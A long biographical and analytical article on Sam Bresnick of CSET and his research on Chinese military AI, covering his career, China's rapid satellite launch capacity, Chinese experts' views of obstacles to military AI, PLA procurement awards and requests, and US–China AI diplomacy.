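# Sam Bresnick: career and research on Chinese military AI

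## Education, early work and the move to CSET

Sam Bresnick is a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington. He studies how China's military thinks about artificial intelligence and what it buys. His CSET staff page, *Sam Bresnick*, also lists US–China technology competition and Chinese technology policy among his subjects, and describes him as a law student at the Georgetown University Law Center. He and his colleague Cole McFaul are the two Andrew W. Marshall Fellows in residence at CSET for 2025–2027. The fellowship comes from a foundation set up by Jaymie Durnan and Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's office for long-range strategic assessment for four decades. In the announcement CSET carried, its director of analysis, Igor Mikolic-Torreira, singled out the pair's use of Chinese sources,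 "from academic writings to administrative and contractual data".

CSET opened in January 2019 under Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's advanced research agency. It is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service and, according to CSET's *2023 Annual Report* (2023), provides decision-makers with "data-driven analysis" of what emerging technologies mean for security. Much of Bresnick's output there consists of reports for people in government, and most of his work on military AI is based on Chinese-language documents.

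The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Chinese Communist Party. In *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024), a podcast from the legal and security site Lawfare, Bresnick explains that Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation in overlapping phases. Mechanization meant adopting modern vehicles and machinery, which the PLA was due to have largely finished by 2020. Informatization connects everything with networks and data. Intelligentization, the newest phase, builds AI and related technologies into military capabilities, and the PLA is pursuing it while still working on informatization. China's related strategy of military-civil fusion draws civilian companies, universities and technology into military development.

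### From French literature to Beijing

Bresnick's first degree, from Brown University, was in comparative literature. In an undated interview for Georgetown University's *Student Spotlight*, he calls his story "a bit winding". He says he studied French literature, spent some time in France and quickly decided that he did not want to live in Europe. A visit to a friend in Korea and a trip to Japan turned his attention to Asia.

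After graduating, he took a fellowship with Princeton in Asia, which places fellows in jobs across the region. He taught English in Chiang Mai, Thailand, for a year, then worked as a journalist in Colombo, Sri Lanka, for another. The programme's newsletter, *Pacific Bridges* (2016), lists him as a Thailand fellow for 2015 and a Sri Lanka fellow for 2016, the earliest firm dates in his career.

He then moved to China to work at the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center for Global Policy, the Beijing centre that his later biographies call Carnegie China. He edited and did foreign policy research there, and found that he wanted to do it for a living. By his own account, after two and a half years there he concluded that he needed a master's to move up in the field, and he began one at Georgetown in the autumn of 2020. This suggests that he joined Carnegie around the start of 2018, though his short biographies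 don't make clear whether the job or the degree came first.

Bresnick's degree was in Asian studies, and Georgetown University's student profile *Sam Bresnick* lists his concentration as politics and security. Because of the pandemic, he spent almost all of the first semester studying remotely from Sri Lanka, and he moved to Washington only for the second year. He singles out two classes. In a course on Chinese politics with a Professor Looney, five students met on Friday afternoons to discuss a book a week. The course convinced him that a China analyst, whatever the subject, has to understand the incentives facing people at each level of the political system. For a research seminar with a Professor Medeiros, he wrote a study of Chinese military diplomacy with Vietnam, Thailand, the Philippines and Indonesia. The study did not concern AI, but it is the first work on the Chinese military that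 he mentions. He later presented it at his CSET job interview and credits it with helping him get the job.

He graduated in 2022. His biography at the online magazine ChinaFile, updated on 6 September that year, lists him as a senior research analyst and assistant editor at Carnegie China, where he worked on US–China relations and Chinese foreign policy and helped manage the centre's research agenda. In August 2020, he and Lucas Tcheyan had argued in ChinaFile that reciprocity should be one tool of American policy towards China, not the whole strategy. He published a second piece there in September 2022, with Nathaniel Sher, warning against overly broad controls on chip exports.

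Bresnick moved to CSET soon afterwards, though the exact start date is not public. The best evidence, though slight, is the date "January 2023" beside his staff entry in CSET's *China's rapid space launch advantage* (2023), a notice about one of his op-eds. That date is consistent with his being at Carnegie in September 2022 and having a CSET report out by July 2023. His law degree has no published start date either. He seems to have begun it before the Marshall fellowship, because a University of Hong Kong speaker biography, *Sam Bresnick*, lists the degree but not the fellowship.

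### Reading Chinese

Bresnick's interviews and biographies do not make clear how he learned Chinese. His old Carnegie Endowment staff page, *Sam Bresnick*, lists English, French and Mandarin Chinese as his languages, but no biography mentions a language course or test. He may well have learned much of it during his years in Beijing, but he does not say so in the Georgetown interview or on the Lawfare podcast.

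His 2024 study of Chinese writing on military AI is better evidence of his ability in the language. He collected about 250 journal papers and narrowed them to about 130 using their titles and abstracts. He told McBrien and colleagues that he then read all of those and kept a detailed log. The work took about six months. These were technical papers, mostly from journals run by the PLA, its affiliated universities or state-owned defence companies, so the study required a solid command of specialised written Chinese. It does not show how well he speaks the language.

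Bresnick has said he took up military AI because he kept hearing two claims in Washington, that China was catching up with or overtaking the United States in military AI and that it cared less about the risks. He asked the people who made them, in government and in the private sector, why they believed it, and "was never quite satisfied" with the answers. So he looked at what Chinese defence experts were writing. It is less clear why he first became interested in the PLA. The seminar paper shows that he was already interested when he wrote it, but he does not explain where the interest came from.

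### Satellites and rapid launch

Bresnick's work on military technology began with space. The earliest report on his CSET page is a July 2023 study of how well China's satellite network could survive an attack. He wrote it with Corey Crowell, a US Space Force officer on a fellowship at CSET. Armed forces rely on satellites for navigation, communications, surveillance and missile warning, and the United States, China, Russia and India have all shown they can destroy a satellite in low orbit.

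China has not published its own goals for resilience, so Crowell and Bresnick (2023), in *Defending the Ultimate High Ground*, used four that American military leaders had set for themselves: spread capability over many satellites, place them in a variety of orbits, build a strong launch industry, and be able to replace satellites at short notice. Using the UN's register of space objects and two public catalogues of satellites and rockets, they found rapid progress on all four. China put 842 satellites into orbit between 1970 and 2022, 419 of them from 2019 to 2022. Half of its 505 launches had taken place since 2017.

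Their main finding was that China appeared to have passed the United States in the last of the four goals, which the US military calls tactically responsive space launch. The advantage comes from solid-fuel rockets. A large liquid-fuel rocket usually needs a purpose-built pad and a long series of preparations, including fuelling, any of which can go wrong. A solid-fuel rocket is less efficient but can be stored for long periods, and a small one can be launched from the truck that carries it. Such rockets carry smaller payloads, so replacing several satellites may take several launches.

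China first launched a solid-fuel rocket into orbit in 2013, with the Kuaizhou-1. By the end of 2022 it had attempted 53 solid-fuel orbital launches, 37 of them with models that can lift off from a truck. Ten of the 53 failed. On 7 December 2019, two Kuaizhou-1A rockets launched six hours apart from separate trucks at the Taiyuan launch centre and put seven satellites into orbit. In the decade to 2022, China made 51 solid-fuel orbital launches and the United States made 11. The United States had carried out one declared test of responsive launch, in June 2021, when a rocket reached orbit 21 days after the order to launch.

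The comparison is strong evidence of a Chinese lead in hardware but weaker evidence of a lead in readiness. It sets a single American test, announced as a test and timed from the launch order, against dozens of Chinese launches that used suitable rockets but may have been planned months ahead. The two launches at Taiyuan show that crews can fire from separate trucks in quick succession, but not how much warning they had. Crowell and Bresnick could not establish how long China takes to build its rockets and satellites, and they claim a lead only in the approach based on mobile, solid-fuel rockets. The lead would matter if crucial satellites were suddenly lost, which they consider unlikely but very serious. They still put the United States ahead in space launch as a whole.

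They advised Washington to store satellites ready for launch, invest in new solid-fuel rockets, and work with commercial companies that could keep a liquid-fuel rocket on standby. They cited SpaceX as an example of what such companies can do, since it flew the same Falcon 9 booster twice in three weeks in April 2022.

The South China Morning Post covered the report and quoted Bresnick on the need to replace damaged satellites quickly. In August, Bresnick made the case again in an op-ed for the trade publication Breaking Defense, starting from Chinese plans for a constellation of almost 13,000 satellites to rival SpaceX's Starlink.

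Crowell and Bresnick sorted the solid-fuel rockets by maker and found that newer companies accounted for only 11 of the 53 launches, five of which failed, while every truck-launched model came from two state-owned aerospace groups and their subsidiaries. Bresnick later looked again at the balance between state firms and newcomers when he studied who sells AI to the PLA.

### Reports and collaborators

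On the Lawfare podcast, Bresnick divided his CSET research into two groups. The first covers what Chinese experts think of the PLA's abilities and of Chinese AI more broadly, and includes the 2024 study of journal articles. The second covers what outsiders can tell is actually happening, and includes his later studies of PLA contract awards and requests for proposal, the public notices in which military units describe what they want to buy. CSET colleagues had published studies of Chinese military purchasing before he arrived. He considers it "pretty much impossible to figure out" whether China is ahead of the United States in military AI, so he studies one body of data at a time. He has also written about American technology companies with business in China and Taiwan, and testified on the subject before a Senate subcommittee.

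The table lists his main CSET reports. His CSET page lists reports, op-eds and press mentions, including some by colleagues alone. It rarely shows the authors beside a report's title.

| Year | Report | Co-authors | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *Defending the Ultimate High Ground* | Corey Crowell | Public records of launches, rockets and satellites |
| 2024 | *Which Ties Will Bind?* | Ngor Luong, Kathleen Curlee | US technology companies' role in Ukraine's defence and their ties to China |
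| 2024 | *China's Military AI Roadblocks* | None | About 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020–2022 |
| 2025 | *Big Tech in Taiwan* | Not named on his CSET page | Investments, research, data centres and supply chains of 17 US companies |
| 2025 | Study of AI contract awards | Cole McFaul, Daniel Chou | 2,857 award notices from 2023–2024 |
| 2026 | *China's Military AI Wish List* | Not named on his CSET page | Thousands of PLA requests for proposal from 2023–2024 |

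McFaul is Bresnick's most frequent collaborator. When the fellowship was announced, McFaul was studying the industrial base behind China's military AI, the role of China's technology-focused stock exchanges in developing new technologies, and the country's basic research. He and Bresnick have also co-written op-eds for Foreign Policy, Barron's and The Hill. Daniel Chou joined them for the study of contract awards, which Bresnick announced in September 2025.

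Emelia Probasco works at CSET on military uses of AI and was one of the colleagues who reviewed the space report before publication. She and Bresnick wrote an op-ed for Breaking Defense on the choices that technology companies would face in a war over Taiwan, and in 2026 they and McFaul published a piece in Foreign Affairs on the PLA's push to adopt AI. Bresnick has also written with Kathleen Curlee about American technology companies in China and, returning to his first subject at CSET, about how reusable rockets could help China's plans to launch very large satellite networks.

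## What Chinese defence experts say is holding military AI back

The two claims that Bresnick kept hearing in Washington had prominent backers. The Pentagon's former software chief told the Financial Times in 2021 that the United States had already lost the AI fight to China, and in July 2023 TIME reported technology leaders' warnings that the country was falling behind. Bresnick (2024) cites both in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. He also cites the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel Congress had set up, for the view that China cares little whether military AI can be trusted.

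Bresnick responded to these views in June 2024, using Chinese sources. Most of the experts whose articles he analysed thought the United States was ahead in the military use of AI. Many had misgivings about using AI systems in war if their operators could not explain, predict or control them.

### How he chose the articles

Bresnick used a 30 March 2023 snapshot of China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a Chinese journal database. He searched the titles and abstracts of papers published from 2020 to 2022 for "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" paired with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability", and for "artificial intelligence" paired with "weapon". He discarded the irrelevant results and read the remaining 130 articles.

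Of these, 59 discussed barriers to developing or using military AI and related technologies. For each one, he logged the authors' worries about the current technology, the difficulties they saw in using it, and any recommendations they made to China. He also noted whether each problem was specific to China or common to all armed forces.

Authors from the PLA or its universities and academies wrote 20 of the 59 papers. Engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Eight of the other 11 gave no affiliation, two came from companies without clear defence links, and one from researchers at government ministries. More than three-quarters of the papers appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other parts of the Chinese government. Bresnick thinks the authors are unlikely to have set out to mislead, because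 they were writing in Chinese for other Chinese specialists.

### Seven barriers

The worries about trust arise because a neural network learns from examples, and its operators often cannot trace why it produced a particular answer. Some authors expected commanders to ignore advice that nobody could explain, while others feared that soldiers would rely on it too much. One article warned against using neural networks in nuclear command or early warning, where a mistake could be catastrophic.

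Data is another problem. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military records are still on paper and that the PLA seldom digitises them, so other units cannot use them to train systems. China has also not fought a war in over four decades. Its exercises produce some data, but they are smaller and less intense than real combat, so a system trained on them may behave differently in battle. Several authors wanted methods that learn from small samples, or help from commercial data companies.

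PLA-affiliated authors writing in the journal *Foreign Affairs Review* cited a 2011 cyberattack on Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to argue that if the most advanced military could not keep intruders out, nobody was safe. AI gives intruders more to attack, because they can make a system err by tampering with its training data, without touching the weapon. Some experts suggested "zero-trust" networks, which check every user and device, including those already inside the network.

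The vice chairman of China's sensor industry alliance wrote that Chinese firms make many kinds of sensors, but that their quality is well below that of the best foreign ones. He expected the rivalry with the United States to make it "impossible" to obtain the most advanced technology from abroad. Other authors proposed compensating for poor quality by deploying large numbers of sensors under the sea and in orbit.

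The experts also worried about communications, because sensor data is of little use if it arrives late. A single remotely piloted drone needs one link to its operator, but the drones in a swarm must constantly exchange data with one another, often while an enemy is jamming them. The experts doubted that existing links had the speed or capacity for this. Some wanted networks that could reorganise themselves when drones were lost.

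The lack of shared technical standards and the difficulty of testing are less obvious obstacles. Without shared standards, one unit's drone may not be able to pass a target to another unit's missile. One complaint was that developers were building systems in "scattered and chaotic conditions", and several authors named unmanned boats and submarines as examples. Some experts pointed out that no one can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. A drone that passes every test alone also has to be tested again as part of its swarm.

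Bresnick considers the lack of standards and testing among the most serious of these problems. PLA strategists expect wars between networks of sensors, communications, computers and weapons, in which a fault in one part can disable the rest. He also found that the US military seemed to share the difficulties with trust, cyber security and communications, but that problems with data, sensors, standards and testing might be more serious for China.

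### How much the articles can show

The search terms probably skewed the collection towards risk, because people who write about deterrence and strategic stability study how nuclear powers avoid war. An article on using AI to schedule repairs would have turned up only if its title or abstract mentioned weapons or deterrence. This skew matters most for the fears of escalation and less for paper records or weak underwater signals, which have little to do with nuclear strategy.

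The report's appendix also prints the Chinese word for "deterrence" where "nuclear weapons" should be. If the search used the wrong word, the error probably had little effect. The Chinese for "nuclear weapon" contains the word for "weapon", so the separate search for "weapon" and "artificial intelligence" should have caught most of the missing articles.

A bigger limit is that the study focuses on 59 of the 130 articles. Bresnick picked them because they discussed barriers, so he was bound to find worried authors. He writes that "some", "several" or "many" experts raised a problem but does not give a count for each problem. The study is therefore much better evidence of what Chinese experts worry about than of how common the worries are.

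He also counted recommendations as evidence of weakness, reasoning that openly criticising the PLA can harm a career. Authors might well disguise a complaint as advice, but engineers also recommend improvements to things that work, and some have their own reasons to stress what is missing. The sensor executive, for example, was asking for state funding for his industry. The Dalian authors' complaint about paper records is stronger evidence because they named a specific fault and worked at a naval academy.

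Bresnick acknowledges that secrecy and censorship limit his work. Many of the authors had no access to classified programmes, and those who did would be unlikely to write about them. He does not claim that any of them influenced the PLA. Authors may also censor themselves, and the state may remove whole publications. Authors unaware of secret advances will make the PLA look weaker than it is, while the removal of criticism will make it look stronger. The published criticism, much of it in official journals, is hard to dismiss as foreign wishful thinking.

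The articles also mostly describe an earlier generation of AI, because ChatGPT came out only a month before the end of the period Bresnick searched. Some described AI as suited only to narrow tasks and unable to handle abstract ideas or reason for itself, which is no longer true of the best systems. Better models do not solve the problems of paper records and lack of combat experience, though, and several other complaints persisted after large language models arrived. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, an October 2025 study from the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research organisation, reports that PLA researchers still named bias, unreliability, a lack of trustworthy data and a shortage of talent as obstacles to using AI in command.

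Larry Wortzel, a retired US Army officer and former military attaché in Beijing, drew a more alarming conclusion from Chinese military writings. He told The Washington Times (2025) that they showed "an aggressive push" towards autonomous systems and AI-enabled "kill chains", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. His account and Bresnick's conflict less than they seem to, because a military can worry about a weapon and still field it, especially if it thinks its rival will. The experts in Bresnick's study also wanted China to build these weapons, because they saw AI as its best chance of overtaking the United States.

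Bresnick's evidence refutes the idea that Chinese defence experts do not care whether military AI can be trusted. It cannot show how cautious the PLA will be in practice, and his later work on procurement is a better guide to what the PLA wants to field. The experts' writings are also weak evidence of an American lead, because several authors based their view partly on publicly reported American tests while knowing the PLA's failings much better. Americans who believe that China is ahead may be making the same mistake, judging China by public reports while knowing more about their own military's failings.

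### Politics and command

The 2024 report left out the complaints about staffing and operational concepts that Bresnick also found in the articles. He had raised some of these questions earlier that year in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. He pointed to China's dependence on foreign chips, doubted that the PLA had enough technically skilled people, and suggested that centralised decision-making could make decision support systems less useful. These systems gather and analyse information and suggest options to a commander. If an officer must wait for permission from above to act on a suggestion, much of the time the software saves is lost. Bresnick also commented on PLA talent and centralised command for The Economist in 2024.

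Bresnick returned to the subject in a Foreign Affairs essay on 31 December 2024. According to CSET's short notice about the essay, *The Obstacles to China's AI Power* (2024), he acknowledged that China was investing heavily in AI to improve decisions, precision and the use of resources, but argued that political and organisational problems could still keep the PLA from using it well on the battlefield. This is an important addition to the earlier report, because money and better engineering can fix a poor sensor more easily than they can change who is allowed to make decisions.

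Wortzel made a similar argument in a paper published the same day. In the PLA, political commissars, who enforce the Communist Party's line, have equal authority with the commanders who run operations. Wortzel told The Washington Times that this shared authority already slows joint operations and would cause more trouble as AI demanded fast, decentralised responses. He and Bresnick differ in emphasis on how restrained Chinese planners are, which makes their agreement about command more persuasive.

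The purges of senior officers have since made the command problem more acute. By August 2026, only two of the seven members of the Central Military Commission, the body at the top of the PLA, remained, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The same article reported that the number of Chinese military articles on AI and command that insisted on the human commander's final authority had risen from 45 to 153. The increase may reflect doubts about the technology, but it may equally reflect the party's determination to stay in control, and a count of articles cannot separate the two.

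The NBR study also raises the possibility that continued corruption among senior officers would lead the PLA's leaders to seek AI-enabled command. Bresnick's argument is therefore more convincing as an explanation of why the PLA may use AI badly than as a reason to expect it to buy less. It is also still a prediction, because no recent war has shown how Chinese commanders would use these tools in combat.

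### The case for talking to Beijing

Many of the experts feared that military AI could start a war or make one harder to stop. They worried that attacks would move too fast for leaders to follow and that a country might not know whether an enemy was already inside its networks. Some thought cyber or autonomous weapons might be used against nuclear forces or the systems that control them. In a 2024 article for Lawfare, summarised in CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, Bresnick drew on more than 50 Chinese papers to show that such fears were common in this literature. But he also noted that under Xi Jinping, China had taken more military risks while showing little willingness to manage crises with the United States.

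Bresnick saw the shared fear as a reason to talk. He thought binding agreements on military AI would be hard to reach, so he proposed three more modest subjects: limiting AI's role in nuclear command and control, setting standards for testing military systems, and agreeing on confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make each side's behaviour easier to read. Testing is a natural choice because both militaries need it and can discuss it without giving up a weapon. But details of how a system fails are also useful to an enemy, so the two sides might agree on general methods and share very little about their own weapons.

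The US and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, shortly before Bresnick's report came out. He called the talks a step in the right direction despite the tensions they exposed. But according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, and the meeting produced no meaningful progress.

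The most concrete result came that November, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, describes the year of "grinding diplomacy" it took. The agreement covers only part of one of Bresnick's three subjects, because a human can make the final decision and still depend on AI for the warning that prompts it. Wortzel also warned in The Washington Times that an adversary might misjudge which Chinese systems were under human control.

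Donald Trump and Xi announced a new AI dialogue in May 2026, to some scepticism. Chris McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He wanted narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls. Jay Kimmel, writing from a diplomat's perspective in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, recalled that earlier efforts had turned into airings of grievances. He also noted that Chinese state media accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

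If China already thinks that American talk of safety is a way to hold it back, McGuire's remedy of tighter controls could look like proof. Bresnick also opposes relaxing the chip controls, so his own position has the same problem. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) suggests leaving export controls off the agenda, sending technical experts along with senior officials, and swapping good practice on shared risks without negotiating a deal. This would avoid the mismatch at Geneva, but only if China agreed to leave out export controls, the subject it had cared about most.

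At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Bresnick saw "little progress on AI", he wrote in *Triumph or Procrastination?* (2026), a collection of short comments by five analysts, including him and Zack Cooper. He expected the incident channel to be of little use because China finds it difficult to share information and communicate during crises. He wrote that binding rules were not under consideration because neither government wanted to slow down and Beijing believed it could manage the near-term risks. At best, he hoped each side would come to understand the other's position on AI safety.

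He was somewhat more hopeful in 2024, when he thought talks might also help prevent an arms race in military AI, though he already doubted they could produce binding agreements.

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Erica Lonergan (2026) points out that the new arrangements cannot be enforced or verified. She suggests judging them as confidence-building measures, like those between the United States and the Soviet Union, which can reduce the risk of accidental escalation without changing the balance of power. By that standard, the dialogue could be worthwhile even if it never leads to a treaty. Bresnick's doubt about the incident channel is harder to answer, because a warning system is useless if one side stays silent in a crisis.

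According to the American account of the summit, a further exchange was to take place by November 2026. Brookings, a Washington research organisation, scheduled an online discussion for 23 November, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on how the two governments were taking the dialogue and the incident channel forward. It is unclear whether the exchange took place on time.

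## What the Chinese military asks for and who supplies it

Chinese experts can recommend a technology for years without the PLA buying it. To see what the military wants and pays for, Bresnick and his CSET colleagues studied its requests for proposal and contract award notices. Requests describe the technology in more detail, but a unit can ask for something no supplier can build. Award notices, which name the winner and often give the contract's value, are better evidence of who the PLA relies on. Neither shows whether a product worked or whether troops used it.

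Before Bresnick, C4ADS examined 8,430 Chinese military procurement announcements in *Open Arms* (2019) for trends in what the armed forces bought. Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy then applied the method to AI in CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), using 343 contracts from 2020. They found that most of the suppliers were private technology companies, so the arrival of the newcomers in Bresnick's later data was not sudden.

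### Who wins the contracts

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. They counted 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts. They used company websites and business registrations to credit each subsidiary's contracts to its parent and to sort the suppliers into three groups. One group, "nontraditional vendors", consists of companies that do not report state ownership.

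| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average disclosed contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |

The contract count for state-owned enterprises is an estimate from their total, their average and the share of their notices that give no value.

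The 243 nontraditional vendors make up 72 percent of the repeat suppliers and won just under half of those suppliers' contracts, but they received only about 26 percent of the disclosed money. The 40 state-owned enterprises received 63 percent. Counting suppliers overstates the nontraditional vendors' importance because China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state conglomerate with hundreds of subsidiaries, counts as one supplier even though it won 90 contracts. Research institutes belonging to state-owned enterprises won $132.9 million, more than all the nontraditional vendors combined.

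The 2,090 notices that give a value add up to $535.5 million over two years, which is small for a military that spends several hundred billion dollars a year.

The public notices leave out classified contracts, which probably include many of the largest orders. The PLA has traditionally bought major weapons from state firms, often without competition, while public tenders help it reach companies it does not already know. Newcomers' share of all military AI work is therefore probably smaller than their share of the public notices. Some newcomers may also have won larger contracts that outsiders cannot see, because a successful public bid can lead to invitation-only work. McFaul and colleagues do not claim that their sample represents everything the PLA buys.

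The researchers define "AI-related" broadly, to include software that may use AI, hardware that may run it, and the collection or labelling of data, so drones and virtual-reality trainers can qualify. They first searched for likely notices by keyword, then checked each project title against a second list of words and had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge the notice separately. When the two results differed, a person decided. The title list includes words as general as "server", "data" and "simulation", so excluding ordinary computer orders depended on the model and the human reviewer.

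The researchers understate the growth in procurement notices. Some notices from January to April 2023 were missing, so they compared May to December in each year. The count rose from 1,039 to 1,249, which is an increase of just over 20 percent, rather than the 16 percent they report. The disclosed value rose by 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. The corrected percentage strengthens their case that purchases grew, although two years of notices aren't enough to tell whether the military bought more or published more notices.

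Their evidence on competition is weaker. Nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts for which their bids were listed, the same share as research institutions and close to the 63 percent for state-owned enterprises. McFaul and colleagues say this challenges the idea that state firms face little competition. But each notice lists at most the three most competitive bids, so many losing bids are missing. The comparison also covers only suppliers that had won at least twice, which leaves out about 2,000 organisations that bid and never won. If most of those were small private firms, newcomers win much less often than the percentages suggest.

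### Newcomers with old connections

iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, more than any other nontraditional vendor. They included a system for processing and translating speech and another to support decisions. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that helped build the Chinese government's surveillance programmes in Xinjiang and Tibet. Washington put iFlytek on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names, in 2019. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in the subsidiary in 2021, but the new owners' ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. It counts as nontraditional because it does not report being owned by or affiliated with the state.

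Sichuan Tengden won only six contracts but is a better example of what military-civil fusion is meant to achieve. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, who had helped design two fighter jets, founded it in 2016. The company sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on surveillance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale is one of the first known cases of a firm outside the state sector supplying a complete military system. Tengden is still hardly independent of the state, since two regional governments have made large investments in it.

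As both companies show, a "nontraditional" vendor is not necessarily private in the usual Western sense. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of these vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The category is still useful for finding suppliers outside the big defence conglomerates.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts worth $19.8 million, which fits the central role that McFaul, Hanna Dohmen, Bresnick and Emily Weinstein described in their 2024 report on the academy, *Fueling China's Innovation*. Seven universities with long-standing defence ties won another 114. But East China Normal University, which an Australian tracker of defence links rates as low risk, won five, including one for navigation software for unmanned vehicles. Beijing University of Technology, which is not in the tracker, won three, including one for a prototype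 to help swarms navigate. A foreign university that relied on the tracker could easily have missed this work.

### What the PLA asks for

In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. They again used GPT-4.1-mini, this time also to translate the documents and extract the main details. They then read a large subset themselves and checked the relevant translations against the original Chinese. They give no error rate for the model.

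The report focuses on what the Pentagon calls C5ISRT: command, control, communications, computers, cyber, intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and targeting. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems, and they left most robots, vehicles, satellites and chips for later publications. CSET covered American computing power in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026).

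The 9,000 requests include early statements of intent as well as formal tenders, so one project may appear more than once, and the PLA may not publish every award. Dividing the 2,857 awards by the number of requests therefore would not give a success rate.

Many requests concerned decision support. Some units wanted software to gather news, social media posts and business data to forecast political tensions or unrest. Others wanted help allocating resources, coordinating large numbers of drones, or combining reports from different sensors to find and follow a target. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA has a particular reason to want these systems, because its leaders do not trust their officers' judgement.

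Another large theme in the PLA's requests was sensing at sea. It asked for better ways to track ships and detect submarines, including models of normal water temperature, salinity and background noise. A submarine is easier to find if a navy knows what the sea is like without one. Probasco and colleagues connect these requests to American submarines, which are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could matter greatly in a war over Taiwan. But the same measurements are useful for fishing, weather forecasting and marine research, and Probasco's team assumed a military or security purpose because the PLA was the buyer.

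The requests about space are similarly ambiguous. Units wanted to identify satellites, predict their orbits and work out the satellites' capabilities. This information could help China protect its own satellites or attack someone else's. The Chinese word for "target" can mean any object a sensor is trying to detect. Some of these notices were also so short that the researchers could not tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics.

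Other units asked for systems to make deepfakes and systems to detect them. Probasco and colleagues place these among the PLA's plans for psychological warfare, alongside tools for studying how opinions spread online. At least one request was for use in Tibet, so the intended audience was not always foreign. The surveillance requests ranged from cameras and facial recognition at military bases to software for inspecting phones and online activity. It is often unclear whether the PLA meant to watch its own personnel or civilians.

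The researchers were surprised that the requests were public, since China usually keeps such matters secret. They think the PLA was trying to attract commercial suppliers. This is plausible, but if so, the public requests may over-represent jobs the PLA thought outsiders could do.

The researchers do not count the requests by purpose, because many documents covered several tasks or gave too little detail, and a count could have misled readers. Their finding that the PLA emphasises countering American strengths therefore depends on their own reading of the documents. It is good evidence that these projects exist but much weaker evidence of how the PLA ranks them.

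### Fast experiments, unknown results

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul think the Chinese military is trying many things quickly. The budgets were mostly small, and many requests wanted the work finished within three to six months. A failed project of that size costs little, and the buyer can still learn from it. The researchers also made this argument in Foreign Affairs on 2 March 2026 (CSET, *China's AI Arsenal*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, they wrote that Beijing was testing what was already available and expected small gains to add up. McFaul had earlier told The Wall Street Journal that "the sheer ambition of what they're trying to do is surprising", as quoted in CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*.

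The breadth is hard to dispute, even with a generous definition of AI, but the speed is less certain. A short deadline may mean that a unit is testing a new idea or that it ordered simple software. Many requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which is odd for a buyer looking for new ideas. The researchers point out that the rule was not universal, since some units asked for models from DeepSeek, an AI company founded in 2023. That is weak evidence of openness to young firms, because an older company can install DeepSeek's freely available models and win the contract itself.

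The bigger limitation is that a request does not establish that the PLA ever used the system. Probasco and colleagues say they do not know whether the requests led to workable products or how well any of them performed. The Foreign Affairs article had a bolder subtitle, "The PLA's Tech Strategy Is Working", according to the news listing *Chinese military procurement documents show the PLA's efforts to use AI* from Ben's Bites. The requests alone cannot support that claim. They do show that the PLA is pursuing a strategy of wide experimentation, which is a smaller but still important finding.

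Outsiders also have little chance of checking the work on the requests. The requests are no longer online, and the researchers left out citations because the documents are sensitive, though they invite readers to contact them about sources. Readers therefore have to trust the researchers' selection and translation. The researchers do list doubtful cases, such as the satellite algorithms, which is a reason to trust them somewhat. The study of award notices is easier to check because it names many suppliers and prints project titles in Chinese.

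Winning large PLA contracts is poor proof of a company's competence. In *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push*, policy analyst Charles Sun (2026) describes Shanxi 100 Trust, a company of 266 people that had clearance for classified projects and had won some of the PLA's largest contracts for installing DeepSeek models. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from military procurement for a year for submitting false bidding materials. The PLA did catch the company, and one case cannot show how common fraud is. Instead of relying on large contracts as evidence, Sun suggests looking at repeat awards, defence-related hiring and verified deliveries.

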